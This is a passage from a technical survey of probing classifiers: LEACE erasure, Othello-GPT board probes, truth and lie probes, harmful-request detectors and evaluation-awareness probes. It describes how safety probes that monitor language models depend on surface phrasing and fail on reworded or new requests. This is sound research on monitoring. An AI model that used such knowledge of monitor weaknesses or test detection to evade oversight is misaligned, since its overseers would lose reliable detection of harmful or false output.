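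*LEACE* (2023) introduced an exact formula for removing a property from representations, derived from the condition that every class has the same average representation. Under this condition, a linear probe's average score is also the same for every class. Cross-entropy is a convex function of these scores, so the average loss within a class is at least the loss at the average score. The probe therefore cannot achieve a lower cross-entropy than one that gives every input the same scores.

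Among all linear maps with a constant shift that meet this condition, LEACE changes the representations least, measured by average squared distance. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) writes it as

*r*(*h*) = *h* − Σ^½ *P* Σ^+½ (*h* − μ)

where μ is the mean representation, Σ is the covariance matrix and Σ^+½ is the pseudoinverse of its square root. The formula first rescales the data so that all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated. The matrix *P* then picks out the direction between the class averages, and Σ^½ undoes the rescaling. For a property with two values, LEACE removes at most one direction. It needs labels to calculate the formula, but not to apply it to new inputs.

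In the example with four people, the averages for the two genders are (0, 2) and (0, −2), so they differ only in the second coordinate. LEACE turns (1, 1) and (1, −3) into (1, −1), and turns (−1, −1) and (−1, 3) into (−1, 1). This removes gender and leaves the profession coordinate unchanged, so a model that uses only profession would behave as before. That answers Kumar and colleagues' objection here.

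The answer is only partial, because profession and gender may really be correlated. Suppose that (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are three times as common as the other two points. The averages for the two genders then also differ in profession, and LEACE has to change both coordinates:

| Original | After LEACE | Profession | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0.5, −0.5) | + | + |
| (−1, −1) | (−0.5, 0.5) | − | − |
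| (1, −3) | (1.5, −1.5) | + | − |
| (−1, 3) | (−1.5, 1.5) | − | + |

A model that uses the size of the profession coordinate would now behave differently, even if it had never used gender. SPLINCE, a successor to LEACE, reduces this problem by also preserving the covariance between the representation and the main-task label.

Gender has not disappeared either. The sign of the first coordinate still predicts it 75% of the time, although no linear probe can beat a constant guess in cross-entropy. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes the same point about AUC, which can stay above chance even when the classes have equal averages. Because the four points remain distinct, an MLP or the later layers of a neural network could recover gender completely. A model whose output stays the same after LEACE may therefore still be using the property in a nonlinear form.

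## A network trained on Othello moves: nonlinear and linear probes compared

In a board game, researchers know exactly what a network would have to represent, and they can check whether its output changes correctly when they edit its activations. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used Othello for such tests. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, which starts with four discs in the center. Each new disc must trap at least one line of opposing discs between itself and another disc of its own color, and the trapped discs then change color. The list of moves determines the whole board, but a disc's current color also depends on the moves made after it was placed.

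The network, Othello-GPT, is a transformer with eight layers of 512 activations. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start. It learned to predict the next move from 20 million games of random legal moves, without receiving the rules or a picture of the board. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. Another copy, trained on a much smaller set of championship games, made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time.

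The network had not simply memorized games. When Li and colleagues retrained it without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible first moves, its error rate was still only 0.02%.

### Probing the 64 squares

For each square, Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether it was empty, black or white. Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 53% of the time. (A footnote in the paper gives 47% as the error rate, but roughly 47% of squares are empty, so that figure should be the accuracy.) The table gives the probes' error rates at the best layer of each network.

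| Network | Linear probe | MLP probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4 | 1.7 |

Training the network on random games lowered the linear probe's error by only about 6 points, but lowered the MLP's by almost 24. On the untrained network, the MLP did little better than the linear probe, so it could not work out the color changes from whatever information about the moves the untrained network preserved. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board and that the representation appears to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

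### Editing the board

To test whether the network uses this representation, they changed the activations until the probe reported a different board, much as Giulianelli and colleagues had done with grammatical number. Each step was

*h′* = *h* − α × ∂*L*/∂*h*

where *L* is the cross-entropy between the probe's output and the desired board, and α sets the size of the step. Changing a single layer would probably not have been enough, because later layers also draw on information from before the edit. The best results came from editing the activations at the latest move in layer 4 and every layer above it.

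Li and colleagues changed one square in each of 1,000 positions. They compared the *N* legal moves on each edited board with the network's top *N* predictions, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed. Errors per position fell from 2.68 without the edit to 0.12 with it. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game could reach the edited board, errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

This is stronger evidence that the network uses the information than a drop in performance after erasure, because random damage would be unlikely to produce the correct moves for a different board. The network also could not have memorized the answers for impossible boards, because those boards never occurred in its training data.

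### "Mine" and "yours"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that a linear probe could read the board state from the same network's activations almost perfectly when they labeled each disc "mine" or "yours", relative to the player to move, rather than black or white. They counted black as "mine" at odd-numbered steps and white as "mine" at even-numbered ones, which is correct unless a player has had to pass.

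| Probe | Labels | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0 |
| MLP | Black, white, empty | 98.7 |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6 |

The two sets of labels are related by the XOR pattern:

| Player to move | Relative label | Color |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Mine | Black |
| Black | Yours | White |
| White | Mine | White |
| White | Yours | Black |

Let *m* be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", let *t* be +1 if black is to move and −1 if white is, and let *c* be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. Then

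*c* = *m* × *t*.

If a layer stores *m* and *t* in separate directions, a linear probe can read either one but cannot multiply them to get *c*. Likewise, if a network stored *c* and *t* this way, linear probes would succeed with "black" and "white" but fail with "mine" and "yours", because *m* = *c* × *t*.

This also explains why the failed linear probe scored about 75%. A probe that recognized every empty square, about 47% of the total, and guessed the color of every disc would be right on 47 + 53/2 = 73.5% of squares. So the probe for black and white had probably learned little more than which squares were occupied.

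The relative labels suit the game because both players follow the same rules. With these labels, a network can use one rule for legal moves, a line of "yours" ending in "mine", instead of separate rules for black and white. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend to only one player's moves at each step and switch players at the next.

The linear probe also made it simpler to edit the network's representation of the board. Adding the probe's "mine" direction to the activations at every layer, to change a disc from "yours" to "mine", reduced the errors per position from 2.72 to 0.10. This worked about as well as the nonlinear edits. Adding the "empty" direction to remove a disc reduced the errors from 2.73 to 0.02.

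### What the probes had computed

The linear probe failed in 2022 because of the choice of labels. The MLP probe probably succeeded partly because it could multiply *m* by *t* itself, which takes only a few hidden units. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the broader worry that the nonlinear probe, rather than the network, had computed the board. The scores on the untrained network already made that unlikely, but they could not show whether the probe had done the last step of converting relative labels into colors.

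In 2022, a researcher who relied only on linear probes would have concluded that Othello-GPT kept almost no record of the discs' colors. Control tasks might not have corrected this mistake, because they measure a probe's ability to memorize, not whether the labels match the distinctions the network makes. A successful MLP probe can suggest that the information is present and that different labels may be worth trying.

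A researcher who searches for labels could move part of the computation into them and then credit the network with it. The risk is small here because the relabeling depends only on whose turn it is. That is the same for all 64 squares, so it can't supply information about which discs have changed color.

Nanda and colleagues give another example, in which a neuron's activation is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents the squared distance linearly and the distance itself nonlinearly. The squared distance might be more useful in a network that calculates gravitational forces, because Newton's law of gravity uses it.

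### How much follows from the moves alone

The comparison with an untrained network is less helpful for the relative labels. Nanda and colleagues report that a linear probe on an untrained network was 34% to 37% accurate, which is worse than always answering "empty". Li and colleagues' error rates correspond to 71% to 73% accuracy for the black and white labels, so something probably went wrong with Nanda and colleagues' baseline.

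Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, provides a better one. It is a classifier that has no access to the network but receives a summary of the moves: whether a player has placed a disc on the square, which player, and how long ago. The summary leaves out all later color changes. The classifier was still 80% accurate for black and white and 81% for "mine" and "yours". Since the full list of moves determines the board, perfect accuracy is possible, and the share of the remaining gap that a probe closes is

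(probe's accuracy − baseline accuracy) / (1 − baseline accuracy).

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 74% | −30% |
| MLP | Black, white, empty | 89% | 45% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99% | 92% |

The linear probe for colors did worse than the classifier that ignores color changes. The linear probe for relative labels did much better, so the network must have computed most of the effects of those changes. The MLP probably scored lower than Li and colleagues' did because Garg trained the probes on fewer positions. With their score of 98.3%, Garg's MLP would have closed about 91% of the gap. Garg notes that a baseline that made rough guesses about color changes would be harder to beat.

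### Is a decoded board a world model?

Many researchers accept the Othello results as evidence of a "world model", an internal representation of the process that produced the training data. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) uses Othello-GPT as an example of a system that learns a hidden model of a game's rules and board. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the discovery to finding two sorts of seeds laid out in a grid that matches the current game. This comparison makes the discovery sound too easy, because anyone can see a grid of seeds, but researchers needed labeled boards to train a probe for every square. The edits to the network's activations support the world-model claim better than the decoding does.

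*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the network as first updating its representation of the board and then using it to find the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues' results don't entirely fit this account, because from about the middle of the game, the network often had all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the complete board. Yet editing the board representation in these late positions still reduced errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several ways to find legal moves, and that some of them don't need the whole board.

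*MetaOthello* (2026) reports that linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" also work on networks trained on several versions of Othello's rules at once, though less well than on networks trained on one version.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, claim to have considerably stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier papers. They trained seven language models on Othello moves, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Mistral, and compared the representations of pairs of models after aligning them with a linear map. The cosine similarities ranged from 69% to 97%. But these models had trained on only 20,000 games each, and their top predictions in random games were illegal 27% to 38% of the time. Models that make so many illegal moves are unlikely to share an accurate representation of the board, so their representations may be similar only because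 they received the same moves.

With the full set of random games, all seven models predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. When Yuan and Søgaard asked for two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 3% and 6%.

The main skeptical test comes from Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They object that many properties may be decodable from a network, and that a probe can't show which ones the network relies on. They therefore gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained Othello networks further on small sets of games with these labels. A network that generalizes from the board should give the same answer to two games that reach the same board by different moves, and often different answers to games that reach different boards. Both scores in the table have a maximum of 1.

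| Transformer | Same board, same answer | Different boards, different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Not trained on Othello | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Trained on Othello | 0.703 | 0.624 |

Learning to predict Othello moves made the transformer no more consistent about identical boards and worse at distinguishing different ones. Vafa and colleagues also tested four other kinds of network, and all five kinds were more likely to give two different boards the same answer if the boards had the same legal moves. When they trained Mamba networks to output the board itself, the networks often got some squares wrong, but the incorrect board frequently had the same legal moves as the real one. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks recover "enough of" the board to predict legal moves.

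These results are compatible with the probing results. A linear probe can find the board if the activations encode it linearly, even if they also encode other information, such as the latest move, but further training can use any of that other information too. The networks may also have been less accurate than Othello-GPT, since the paper reports their share of legal predictions as about 90% in one place and nearly 100% in another. The experiment is still good evidence against the stronger claim that a network which has learned the board will also use it when learning something new. Networks that did better on this test also did better at learning other facts about the board, such as which color had more discs.

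The disagreement over whether Othello-GPT has a world model is partly about what "world model" means, so higher probe accuracy would not settle it. Defenders can argue that the network's predictions follow the board state it represents internally, even when researchers edit that representation, while skeptics can reply that a world model should help with more than the one task the network was trained on.

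The answer may also depend on the training games. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites an earlier test in which a network trained on championship games accepted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it produced were invalid. The network trained on random games did not have these problems. Li and colleagues had already found a difference between two such networks in 2022. Their MLP probe misread 9.4% of the squares in the network trained on championship games and 1.7% in the one trained on random games.

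## Truth and harm classifiers on large language models

Around 2023, researchers began to probe large language models for properties of whole texts, such as whether a statement is true or a request is harmful. Earlier researchers mostly used probes to learn about a network, but many now want a detector that runs alongside a model and flags false or dangerous text. Such a detector adds little computation because the model already computes the activations it uses. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, cite a probe for high-stakes conversations that rivaled specially trained monitoring models while using up to a million times less computation.

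A part-of-speech probe learns from ordinary sentences, which contain both nouns and verbs. For truth or harm probes, researchers usually collect one set of positive examples and one set of negative examples, and the two sets may differ in ways unrelated to truth or harm.

### True and false statements

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, compiled 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics, they took true statements from a table and made false ones by substituting a value from another row, so "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" became "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They gave the statements to two 32-layer language models, OPT-6.7B and Llama 2 7B, and recorded a layer's 4,096 activations at the end of each statement.

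Their probe was an MLP with three hidden layers and over a million weights. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not reuse what it had memorized about particular cities or companies. At the best of the five layers they tried, average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7B and 83% for Llama 2, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy on Llama 2 ranged from 69% for chemical elements to 92% for cities. The same classifier trained on BERT's representations of the statements averaged only 54%.

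To check for memorization, Azaria and Mitchell shuffled the labels and retrained the probe on activations from OPT-6.7B. Its accuracy on its own training data was 62.5%, compared with 86.4% for the real labels. The low score probably reflects the short training, only five passes through the data, rather than, as they conclude, a lack of capacity to overfit completely. With one topic left out, at most 5,472 statements remain, and by Cover's count even a linear classifier on 4,096 activations could fit almost any labeling of so few points in general position. The results on unseen topics are better evidence against memorization.

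The probe was less accurate on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7B had generated itself. Its accuracy was 60% at the layer that had performed best in earlier tests and 64% at the layer that performed best on these sentences. The probe classified about 70% of them as true, while human judges judged only 48.6% true. When Azaria and Mitchell used some of the sentences to choose a stricter threshold, accuracy on the rest rose to 71%. The probe could still partly rank the sentences by truth, but its original threshold did not suit the new data.

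### The negation test

Azaria and Mitchell trained their classifier only on affirmative statements, as *Truth is Universal* (2024) notes. In *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann tested the method on LLaMA 30B and found that it failed on statements containing the word "not". A method by Burns and colleagues, which searches for a truth direction without labels, also failed to generalize in basic ways.

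Negation makes a good test because it reverses the label but keeps nearly all of the words. Let *a* be +1 if the two names in a statement belong together, as Paris and France do, and −1 if they don't. Let *n* be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Whether the statement is true (+1) or false (−1) is then

*t* = *a* × *n*.

This is the same XOR pattern as with the colors of Othello discs. If every training statement is affirmative, *n* is always +1 and *t* equals *a*. A probe that detects only the association between the names would then classify every affirmative statement correctly, even on unseen topics, but would misclassify every negated statement.

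Azaria and Mitchell's probe cannot have relied on association alone, because it correctly scored "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress" as false even though the name and the profession are associated. But both negated examples in their paper are false, so the probe may have treated "not" as a sign of falsehood.

### Statements and their opposites

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, responded to this criticism with more varied data. They used sets of simple statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, and paired each set with a set of opposite statements. For example, they paired statements that a city is in a country with statements that it is not, and statements that one number is larger than another with statements that it is smaller.

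The negated statements also helped to separate truth from likelihood. For affirmative statements about cities, truth correlated at 0.85 with the log probability that Llama 2 70B assigned to the statement. The correlation was −0.63 for negated statements, because "France" is the country to which the model assigns the highest probability after "The city of Paris is not in".

To choose where to probe, Marks and Tegmark ran the model on the false statement that Chicago is in Canada. They then replaced the model's activations, one position and layer at a time, with those from a true statement about Toronto. Replacing activations at the end of the statement made the model much more likely to label it true, so they probed there.

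In early layers of Llama 2 13B, the direction from false to true for statements about cities pointed the opposite way from the direction for their negations. In later layers the two directions were at right angles, and later still they lined up. A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Let *u* be the change in activations when a statement goes from false to true, and *v* the change when its two names go from unrelated to related. For affirmative statements the two changes go together, so the direction from false to true is *u* + *v*. For negated statements it is *u* − *v*. The dot product of these directions is

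(*u* + *v*) · (*u* − *v*) = ‖*u*‖² − ‖*v*‖²

which is negative when association has the larger effect on the activations, zero when the effects are equal, and positive when truth has the larger effect. Marks and Tegmark suggest much the same explanation, with early layers representing something like close association and later ones a more general notion of truth.

Training on both sets helps because averaging *u* + *v* and *u* − *v* cancels out the association and leaves *u*.

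### Difference-of-means probes

A difference-of-means probe uses this kind of averaging directly. It subtracts the average representation of the false statements from that of the true ones,

θ = μ₊ − μ₋

and scores a new representation *h* by its projection θ · *h*. Marks and Tegmark call this a mass-mean probe. Nothing needs to be optimized, and the probe cannot change its direction to deal with a few difficult examples.

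A difference-of-means probe can memorize some labels, but fewer than logistic regression can. With 1,000 activations per input, logistic regression can fit coin-toss labels for 1,000 inputs. A difference-of-means probe gets only about 84% of those labels right if the activations are independent and normally distributed, and about 62% with 10,000 inputs.

The two kinds of probe can also disagree when both classify perfectly. In the earlier example with profession and gender, a probe that maximizes the distance between its boundary and the nearest examples gives both coordinates equal weight, while the difference between the averages uses gender alone. Logistic regression tends toward this maximum-distance boundary when the data are separable, and Marks and Tegmark give this as their reason for preferring averages. However, the averages reflect every difference between the two sets of examples,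 including differences unrelated to truth. Using averages therefore reduces the risk of memorization, but the result still depends on which examples the researcher chooses.

Marks and Tegmark's probes of Llama 2 13B and 70B transferred well to other kinds of statement. Probes trained on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were more than 95% accurate on statements about Spanish translations, whichever training method the researchers used. Probes trained on likely and unlikely text that made no factual claims did worse than chance on some of the sets where true statements tend to be improbable, so likelihood alone cannot explain the other probes' success.

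Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the directions affected the models' answers. They showed a model two labeled translations and a third to label, then added the probe's direction to the activations for a false translation or subtracted it for a true one. They scaled each direction so that adding it would raise the probe's score for the average false statement to that of the average true one. In the table, 0 means the change had no effect, and 1 means the model labeled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it normally labels true ones, or the reverse.

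| Training examples | Probe | 13B: false to true | 13B: true to false | 70B: false to true | 70B: true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
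| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Difference-of-means directions usually had the larger effect, although the probes were about equally accurate on the translations. But the last row weakens the case that these directions represent truth, because the difference between likely and unlikely text moved the 13B model 70% of the way from "FALSE" to "TRUE", almost as far as the direction from statements about cities did. Marks and Tegmark point out that truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95 among the translations. The interventions therefore cannot clearly separate the two properties, and repeating them on negated statements would be a better test.

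The transfer results are stronger evidence, but Marks and Tegmark admit that the statements they used are all uncontroversial, so a probe for what people commonly believe would do equally well on them.

The advantage of difference-of-means directions in changing a model's output holds for only some properties. Bajwa and Poesio compared them with logistic regression probes on Llama 3.1 8B. For deception and high-stakes conversations, logistic regression was better at detecting the property, while difference-of-means directions were better at changing the model's output. For sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false claim, the pattern reversed. They trace part of the reversal to the data.

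### Harmful requests

Probes for harmful requests have scored near 100%, but mostly on test examples from the same collections as the training data. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained support vector machines on the last layer of several language models to separate harmful requests from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. They then tested the probes on three other collections: Dolly, which contains only harmless requests, and HarmBench and AdvBench, which contain only harmful ones. The table shows the percentage of requests that the probes flagged as harmful.

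| Model | Harmful training examples | Accuracy on similar data | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 100.0 | 20.8 | 16.5 | 21.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 10.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 14.4 | 13.0 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 16.0 | 30.5 | 43.4 |

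The first probe on Gemma-3-27B, which had reached 100% accuracy, caught only 16.5% and 21.7% of the harmful requests in the new collections. A badly placed threshold may partly explain these low figures, but the probe also flagged 20.8% of the harmless requests in Dolly, so it was hardly separating harmful requests from harmless ones. The probe on Qwen2.5-14B retained some ability to tell them apart.

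One likely reason is the form of the requests. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions and Alpaca mostly of instructions, so a probe could separate them by sentence type. HarmBench and AdvBench consist mostly of instructions, which such a probe would classify as harmless.

Wang and colleagues compared their probes with Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that doesn't use the language model. It counts how often each word, pair of words or triple occurs in the harmful and the harmless training examples, then adds up the evidence for a new request:

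log *P*(harmful) + Σ log *P*(*w* | harmful)

where *w* runs over the word sequences in the request. It computes the same sum for "harmless" and picks the class with the larger total. If a phrase makes up 0.3% of the phrases in harmful examples and 0.01% of those in harmless ones, each occurrence multiplies the odds of harm by 30.

On test data similar to the training data, Naive Bayes was 84% to 100% accurate, and mostly above 95%. The original test was therefore so easy that a near-perfect score is no evidence that a probe detects harm. This doesn't prove that the probes used the same phrases as Naive Bayes. Wang and colleagues report Naive Bayes scores only for such data, so it also isn't clear whether the probes generalized any better. Probes on the first layer reached 94% to 98% on the same kind of data, which again suggests that the task needed little of the model's processing.

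In a more direct test, Wang and colleagues changed the meaning of the requests but kept their form. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful words, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Across three models and four collections, probes trained on the original requests still flagged 63% to 92% of the altered ones as harmful. When GPT-4o then paraphrased altered requests from two of the collections, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless.

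Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes depended on phrasing. The results for the altered requests support this, but the recovery after paraphrasing is weaker evidence without the same test on harmful requests, because a probe that classified everything GPT-4o paraphrased as harmless would produce the same result. The probes also reacted to individual words, flagging as harmful 40% to 80% of harmless requests such as "How to kill a Python process".

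When Wang and colleagues asked smaller models from the same three families whether requests were harmful, the models were at least 96.5% accurate on both harmful and harmless collections. A probe's failure on new data is therefore not evidence that the model cannot distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. But the question may have prompted the models to compute something that they would not compute for the request alone, so the activations that the probes used may have lacked this information.

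Wang and colleagues also call superficial learning "inherent to the probing paradigm". This claim is too strong, because they trained all their different classifiers on the same kind of data, and Marks and Tegmark improved transfer by changing the training data.

### One property, 36 pairs of prompts

Researchers also use difference-of-means probes to measure whether a model detects that someone is testing it. They average the activations for prompts that announce a test, subtract the average for prompts that resemble ordinary use, and see how well the resulting direction separates other examples. Two studies had found opposite relationships between this score and model size. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six ways of announcing a test and six ways of suggesting ordinary use, then combined them into 36 pairs around identical task texts. The score was

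max over layers *l* of |AUC*ₗ* − 0.5|.

Across four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the correlation between this score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending on the pair of prompts. It was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. Four models are very few for a correlation, but each pair's trend was similar when Noël recalculated it on separate halves of the test examples. Two other model families also produced both positive and negative correlations. Both published results fall within the range Noël obtained by changing only the prompts.

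Memorization cannot explain this. Two directions from the same prompt pair but different task texts had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different prompt pairs had a similarity of 0.37. Collecting more task texts would therefore barely change a direction, but rewording the prompts changes it a lot. Noël recommends using many prompts and reporting the score for each.

### Older controls on newer probes

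Noël also adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. Giving each word a random label would make little sense here, because the labels belong to whole prompts. One of the two published studies had used 204 pairs of prompts that differed only in the answer letter. Noël randomly reversed the difference within each pair,

*d* = (1/*n*) Σ *sᵢ*(*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*)

where *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the activations for the two prompts in pair *i*, and *sᵢ* is randomly +1 or −1. This direction comes from the same prompts and the same calculation, but it has no consistent connection to being tested. A second control used random directions that changed from layer to layer about as gradually as the real ones.

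The directions with randomized labels reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published score was 0.190, while the randomized-label control scored 0.220 or 0.203, depending on how Noël formatted the prompts. None of the four models beat the control by two standard deviations in both formats. Random directions can score this high partly because the score uses the best layer and ignores the direction's sign. The correct baseline is therefore a meaningless direction's score under the same rules, not zero.

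The test examples were also easy to separate without a language model. The positives were artificial multiple-choice questions and the negatives were real user requests. A classifier that used only word counts reached an AUC of 0.993. Noël warns against concluding that word counts beat the probe, because the word-count classifier learned from labels in the test collection and the probe did not. But the result shows that any direction related to prompt format could score well.

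*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) tested whether a model had seen a benchmark's questions during training by probing for a difference between those questions and similar ones it had not seen. One required control was a surface classifier, which used everything about the text that might separate the two groups, including character sequences, length, punctuation and how predictable the text was to another language model. Braun also required tests with random labels and random directions.

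Braun found that subtracting the surface classifier's accuracy from the probe's can give badly wrong results. In simulations where the model had not seen either group, increasing the surface classifier's features from 96 to 1,200 lowered its accuracy from 65.2% to 57.0%, because it had more weights to learn from the same number of examples. This increased the probe's apparent advantage, and the rate of false alarms rose from 3% to 99%. Selectivity avoids this particular problem because both of its scores come from the same kind of probe on the same activations.

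Braun instead tested how the probe's accuracy changed from layer to layer, which cancels any fixed baseline. On real models, surface differences also affected this pattern, so Braun estimated their effect by comparing unseen questions with each other. These estimates varied more than the scores with random labels did. Including this uncertainty raised the only significant *p*-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745. Braun found no sign of contamination even in models that their developers had deliberately trained on benchmark questions, so the method may be too weak to detect it.

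Limiting a probe's capacity, which helped with parts of speech, does little to keep it from relying on surface features. On Gemma-3-4B, logistic regression and an MLP failed on Wang and colleagues' altered requests much as the support vector machine did. Measuring description length would probably not expose the problem either, since a difference in format may be very easy to learn and so give a short code. Interventions are still useful, but they need a comparison direction, such as Marks and Tegmark's direction for likely text. Held-out examples are also still necessary, but they must come from new collections or topics, because a random split leaves the same shortcuts in the training and test data.

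Braun prefers to choose examples so that nobody could tell the two groups apart from the text alone, ideally by assigning them at random. That works for contamination, but not for truth or harm, which depend on what the text says. For those properties, researchers can only remove particular shortcuts. Bajwa and Poesio did this for sycophancy by including cases in which the user was right. These made up 29% of their non-sycophantic examples, and a probe that detected only agreement would misclassify them.
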